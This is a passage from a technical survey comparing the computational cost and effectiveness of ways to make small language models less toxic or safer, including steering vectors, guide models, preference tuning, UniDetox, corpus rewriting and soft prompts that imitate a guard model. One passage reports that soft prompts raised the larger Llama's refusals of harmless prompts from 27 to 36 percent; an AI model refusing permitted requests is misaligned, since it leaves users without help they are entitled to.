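The results don't show how many false claims a detector would miss in practice. The comparison covers only false claims, and true ones may score even lower, in which case a suitable cut-off could separate the two. Chakrabarti also doesn't claim to have tested the best available detectors. But a fixed cut-off that only just catches the first error would miss many of the later ones. Checking each claim in a separate prompt, without the preceding answer, would remove the false premise and might make some of those later errors easier to detect.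 It can't help with a falsehood that the model keeps repeating when asked afresh.

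## Is steering a small model cheaper than retraining it or using a larger one?

Steering a small model is cheaper than using a larger one if the steering takes little computation, as with a steering vector or a pair of very small guides. With two guides as large as the model they steer, a 1-billion-parameter model takes as much computation to run as a 3-billion one. Retraining adds no computation per token, so it usually becomes cheaper than running large guides once a model serves many people. None of the experiments described here compares a steered small model with a larger one at equal compute.

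### Operations and memory per token

A language model performs about two arithmetic operations per parameter for every token, one multiplication and one addition. This estimate excludes the work of looking back at earlier text, which grows with the length of the text. It agrees well with *Distilling Safe LLM Systems via Soft Prompts for On Device Settings* (Alfarra, Pinneri and colleagues, 2026), which lists 2.15 billion operations per token for a Llama model with about one billion parameters and 6.24 billion for one with about three billion.

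The table applies the rule to a writer with one billion parameters. Memory assumes 4 bits per parameter.

| Set-up | Operations per token | Compared with the writer alone | Memory for parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writer alone | 2.0 billion | 1 | 0.5 GB |
| Writer and two guides of 1 billion | 6.0 billion | 3 | 1.5 GB |
| Writer and two guides of 0.1 billion | 2.4 billion | 1.2 | 0.6 GB |
| Writer and one steering vector | 2.0 billion | 1.000002 | 0.5 GB |
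| Unsteered model of 3 billion | 6.0 billion | 3 | 1.5 GB |

A steering vector for a model of this size has about 2,000 numbers. Scaling them and adding them to the activations takes about 4,000 operations, and storing them takes a few kilobytes.

A steering method can add a lot of computation while adding little memory. Self-debiasing and context-aware decoding run the same model twice, which doubles the operations but requires only one copy of the parameters. A small guide can also require a lot of computation if it runs many times. In reward-augmented decoding, a guide of 0.1 billion parameters that rates 20 candidates needs 4 billion operations per token, twice as many as the model generating the text.

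### Why steering can take longer than the operation count suggests

When a model generates a single text, the processor has to fetch the model's parameters from memory for every token, which often takes longer than the arithmetic. The layers also run one after another, and each takes a little time to start, however small it is. GPT-2 Small has 12 layers and the 1-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 has 16. If this startup time dominated, adding two 12-layer guides to Llama would raise the number of steps from 16 to 40, and each token would take 2.5 times as long, rather than the 1.2 times calculated from the operation count.

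Inefficient software can add more delay than the extra computation alone would. In the DExperts replication by Surana and colleagues, the time per text rose tenfold, from 0.2 to 2.0 seconds, although three models of equal size should need only three times as many operations. The delay can also be shorter than the number of operations suggests, because a graphics card can run some calculations at the same time. When Xu and colleagues added a toxic copy of their model, the time per token rose by only about 40 percent. A developer therefore has to measure the delay on the device that people will use.

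### Preference tuning without a larger teacher

Preference tuning changes a model's parameters once, and afterwards the model runs at its usual cost. In the tests of TRACE and LTLA, it reduced toxicity nearly as much as the guides did. The pairs of texts it needs often come from people or from a larger model. Zhang, Jiang and Zou (2026), in *Cleansing the Artificial Mind*, had each model make its own pairs:

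1. The model continues thousands of prompts from ToxiGen and flags the expressions in its own text that it considers toxic. The 50 most frequent ones form a list.
2. While the model continues new prompts, the method checks each new word against the list. If the word is on it, the model judges whether the sentence is toxic.
3. If so, the model rewrites the sentence. The original and the rewrite form a pair.
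4. DPO trains the model to prefer the rewrites.

For a rewrite y⁺ and a toxic original y⁻, the training minimises

loss = −log σ(β · [log(π(y⁺)/π₀(y⁺)) − log(π(y⁻)/π₀(y⁻))])

where π is the model in training, π₀ the model before training, β a strength setting and σ a function that turns any number into one between 0 and 1. If training has made the rewrite twice as likely and the original half as likely, the bracket equals log 4, or 1.39. With β = 0.1, the loss is then 0.63, down from 0.69 at the start.

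The table gives the percentage of outputs that Perspective API scored above 0.5 on 4,000 ToxiGen prompts, by the source of the training pairs.

| Model | Before tuning | Pairs written by people | Pairs made with ChatGPT | The model's own pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 33.7 | 16.3 | 17.2 | 8.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 37.1 | 33.6 | 30.7 | 13.7 |
| Llama-3-8B | 38.3 | 30.1 | 28.0 | 21.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 39.5 | 27.8 | 25.3 | 20.0 |

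The models' own pairs worked best, so a larger teacher was unnecessary. But they had an advantage because, unlike the other two collections, they came from ToxiGen prompts like those in the test. In a fairer comparison on Llama-3.2-3B, Zhang and colleagues gave the same 6,000 prompts to CMD, which uses Perspective API and a separate language model to produce its rewrites. The toxic share was 14.4 percent with CMD's pairs and 11.4 percent with the model's own. Neither set of pairs lowered accuracy on MMLU.

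The approach requires a model that recognises toxic text well. On labelled ToxiGen sentences, Llama-3.2-3B missed 9.5 percent of the toxic ones and wrongly flagged 4.7 percent of the harmless ones. One version of Microsoft's similarly sized Phi-3-mini wrongly flagged 30.5 percent of the harmless ones. Zhang and colleagues used only models that did well on this test. Models with fewer than one billion parameters may not recognise toxic text well enough.

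### Text distilled from a small model

UniDetox moves the contrast between two models from decoding into training data. Lu, Isonuma and colleagues (2025), in *UNIDETOX*, trained a copy of GPT-2 XL, which has 1.5 billion parameters, on about 25,000 examples of hate speech. They then sampled 640 texts that the original model finds likely and the toxic copy finds unlikely, and trained other models on them. The score of a text x is approximately

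log p_base(x) − log p_toxic(x) ≈ (θ_base − θ_toxic) · ∇ log p_base(x)

where θ stands for the parameters. The last factor is the direction in which training on x would move them. If learning hate speech raised a certain parameter from 1.0 to 1.2, the method favours texts that would push it below 1.0. The texts don't need to mention toxicity at all, and the published examples are invented news reports, a piece on climate models and a motorcycle advertisement.

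The table gives toxicity probability on ToxiGen prompts according to Perspective API, percent accuracy on MMLU, and the diversity of two-token sequences. DExperts used only a toxic guide here.

| Model | Toxicity before | With DExperts | With UniDetox | MMLU, before and after UniDetox | Diversity, before and after UniDetox |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 0.41 | 0.37 | 0.25 | 32.1, 31.4 | 0.43, 0.37 |
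| OPT-6.7B | 0.68 | 0.44 | 0.13 | 34.4, 30.2 | 0.41, 0.27 |
| Falcon-7B | 0.44 | 0.11 | 0.17 | 39.3, 34.0 | 0.43, 0.23 |
| LLaMA2-7B | 0.42 | 0.26 | 0.14 | 41.7, 36.3 | 0.42, 0.24 |

The method used no larger model, and its texts worked on models more than four times the size of the one they came from. But the losses are substantial. On MMLU, where guessing scores 25 percent, LLaMA2-7B lost about a third of its lead over guessing. A gentler training setting preserved diversity but lowered that model's toxicity only to 0.35. On the chat version of LLaMA2-7B, which was already less toxic, the gentler setting raised toxicity slightly.

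The comparison with DExperts is also uneven. UniDetox makes text more predictable, and Lu and colleagues limited the perplexity of the competing methods to 10 percent above UniDetox's highest value. For GPT-2 XL, the only small model in the test, this limit left DExperts at the weakest of the 20 strengths they tried.

Preparing UniDetox for all four models took about 4.4 hours on one A100 graphics card, 2.5 for the toxic copy and 1.9 for the rest. DExperts took 23.5 hours because Lu and colleagues trained a toxic copy of each model, and three of the models have about 7 billion parameters. Using guide models much smaller than the model being steered would have reduced that time.

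### When retraining pays for itself

Training takes about six operations per parameter per token, three times as many as generating text. UniDetox's final training uses 3,000 steps of eight texts with up to 256 tokens each. That is at most 6.1 million tokens, or about 37 million operations per parameter. This total leaves out the toxic copy, which DExperts also needs. Two guides as large as the writer add four operations per writer parameter to every generated token, so they match the training's computation after about 9 million tokens. Two guides one tenth the writer's size match it after about 92 million.

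A person who generates 10,000 tokens a day would take two and a half years to reach 9 million tokens, while a service with 1,000 such users would take less than a day. Preference tuning is probably similar. Training on 20,000 pairs of 200 tokens each would take 32 million operations per parameter, assuming eight operations per parameter for each token, including a run of the original model for comparison. Compared with a steering vector, which adds very little computation, retraining never saves as much computation as it uses.

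### Cleaning the training data

*Detoxification for LLM* (Shao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) proposes removing toxicity from the text used in pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from its full corpus, instead of correcting the finished model. Qwen2.5-3B, a model with 3 billion parameters, rewrites the toxic text with the help of a 0.5-billion-parameter model trained on hate speech. At each step, the method lowers the scores of the tokens that the toxic model favours most compared with Qwen2.5-3B. It penalises more tokens, and penalises them more heavily, when the two models disagree more. The method produces 18 versions of every text, three at each of six temperatures, and keeps the one with the best combined score for low toxicity and similarity to the original.

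Shao and colleagues trained finished models further on 640 of the rewritten texts and did no pretraining. On ToxiGen prompts, GPT-2 XL's toxicity probability, as measured by Detoxify, fell from 0.54 to 0.18, compared with 0.42 for UniDetox in the same test. For the three models with about 7 billion parameters, it fell from 0.59–0.79 to 0.13–0.16. GPT-2 XL lost only one point on MMLU, but its output diversity fell from 0.43 to 0.22, and it wrote about twice as many very short continuations.

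The low toxicity scores may also overstate how well the method works, because Detoxify both selected the rewrites and graded the trained models. The method is designed to preserve meaning, which is a weakness when the original text is prejudiced. In one of the published rewrites, the speaker still feels uneasy whenever a Black man enters the shop.

The rewriting model is twice the size of GPT-2 XL, so it doesn't count as much larger here, though rewrites by a 7-billion-parameter model lowered toxicity further. The experiments ran on a single graphics card, but cleaning a full corpus would take far more computation. Generating 18 versions of each text with models totaling 3.5 billion parameters takes about 126 billion operations per token, compared with 6 billion to train a 1-billion-parameter model on that token. Rewriting everything would therefore take 21 times as much computation as the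 training. If only 1 percent of the text needed rewriting, it would add about 21 percent to the training computation, or just over 1 percent with a single version per text. Cleaner data could also make later steering less effective, as the experiment with 4chan posts suggests.

### Learned prompts in place of a guard

Many systems add a guard model, which reads the finished answer and replaces it with a refusal if it looks unsafe. The user can't see any of the answer until the guard has checked it. Alfarra and colleagues at Qualcomm trained small models to imitate a guarded model without running the guard. They put 100 learned vectors, called soft prompts, in front of the user's text and left the model's parameters unchanged.

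During training, the model answers a prompt with a text y, and the guard estimates the probability s that the answer is safe. The soft prompts then change to maximise

s · min(0, log(q(y)/s)) + (1 − s) · min(0, log(q(refusal)/(1 − s)))

where q is the probability that the model assigns with the soft prompts in place. If the guard considers an answer only 10 percent likely to be safe, training raises the probability of the refusal until it reaches 90 percent. One pass through 10,000 prompts was enough. The computing costs, in billions of operations per token, are as follows:

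| Writer | Alone | With soft prompts | With the guard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, 1 billion | 2.15 | 2.35 | 4.60 |
| Qwen2, 1.5 billion | 2.84 | 3.10 | 5.28 |
| Gemma 2, 2 billion | 4.55 | 5.00 | 7.00 |
| Llama, 3 billion | 6.24 | 6.80 | 8.68 |

Soft prompts added 9 to 10 percent to computation and less than 1 percent to memory use. Running the guard doubled the computation for the smallest writer but added only 39 percent for the largest, because the guard stays the same size. The guard also increased memory use by 30 to 100 percent.

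The guard has one billion parameters, no more than any of the models it was used to train, so the method does not rely on a larger model in the sense used here. But an 8-billion-parameter guard scored the results, and its scores helped determine the training settings for the usefulness comparisons. A developer would need another way to score results to avoid using the larger guard.

The test used 400 harmful requests from HarmBench, so it measured whether models refuse to help with harm, not whether they write insults. The soft prompts raised the share of safe answers by about 20 percentage points for Gemma 2 and the larger Llama. A learned steering vector barely helped the smaller Llama and made the larger one less safe, so the method that needed the least computation was not good enough here. The soft prompts also made the larger Llama less useful. It refused 36 percent of 2,000 harmless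 prompts, up from 27 percent, and its score on school mathematics fell from 52.5 to 48.5 percent.

### Comparisons at equal compute

The same experiments include the closest thing to an equal-compute test. IBM's Granite Guardian judged that the 1-billion-parameter Llama with soft prompts answered 98.25 percent of the harmful requests safely, and the plain 3-billion-parameter one 95.75 percent. The small model gave 7 unsafe answers against 17, using 38 percent as much computation as the larger one. The difference in safety is only just larger than chance would explain, and the comparison does not measure how useful the two models are.

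In Shao and colleagues' results, GPT-2 XL steered with LM-Steer had a toxicity probability of 0.42, while unsteered models with about 7 billion parameters scored between 0.59 and 0.79. But GPT-2 XL was already less toxic than those models without steering, at 0.54, and the larger models are base models from other families. Zhang and colleagues' 3-billion-parameter Llama was also less toxic after preference tuning than either 8-billion-parameter one, tuned or not, so these results support retraining more strongly than steering as an alternative to using a larger model.

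A 3-billion-parameter model restricted to a list of fitting names scored higher on factuality than an unrestricted 8-billion-parameter model, but the list gave the smaller model part of the answer.

A proper test would cap the number of operations per token and compare every option within that limit. In the Qwen 3.5 family, a 0.8-billion-parameter model with two guides of its own size runs 2.4 billion parameters per token, slightly more than the unsteered 2-billion model. The test should include tuned versions of both, the small model after preference tuning, and the small model writing three drafts from which a scorer picks one. The researchers would choose steering strengths on prompts not used in the test, have people rate a sample for toxicity, and count correct, wrong and declined answers to factual questions. They should also report memory use and delay on the same phone, since options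 with equal operation counts can differ in both.

### Which option suits whom

On a phone without a connection, memory is the tightest limit, and a single user generates too little text to justify much training. But the manufacturer can train once for all its customers, so a preference-tuned model is the natural choice. If the manufacturer uses a finished model, soft prompts or conditional activation steering fit better than two full-sized guides. None of these options supplies missing facts, so the phone also needs stored documents and a model that declines to answer when they don't help. Calibration training can make the model better at knowing when to decline.

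A firm that cannot change a model's weights has to work with the access the provider gives it. If the provider returns token probabilities, small guide models can reweight them, as DExperts did with GPT-3 Ada. If it returns only text, the firm can supply documents, request several drafts or check the answers. A checker needs the same evidence as the model that wrote the answer. *SAFESHIELD* (Zhou, Sentis and Choudhary, 2026) tested a set of checks for small models. When the final check did not have the retrieved evidence, its accuracy in deciding whether to release an answer fell from 96.0 to 69.5 percent.

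A developer who can retrain should usually start with preference tuning, because it adds no delay and the evidence on small models shows little loss of knowledge. Its changes also stay in the weights of a downloaded model, whereas users can leave out steering. Steering is still useful for settings that vary between users, such as a stricter filter for children.
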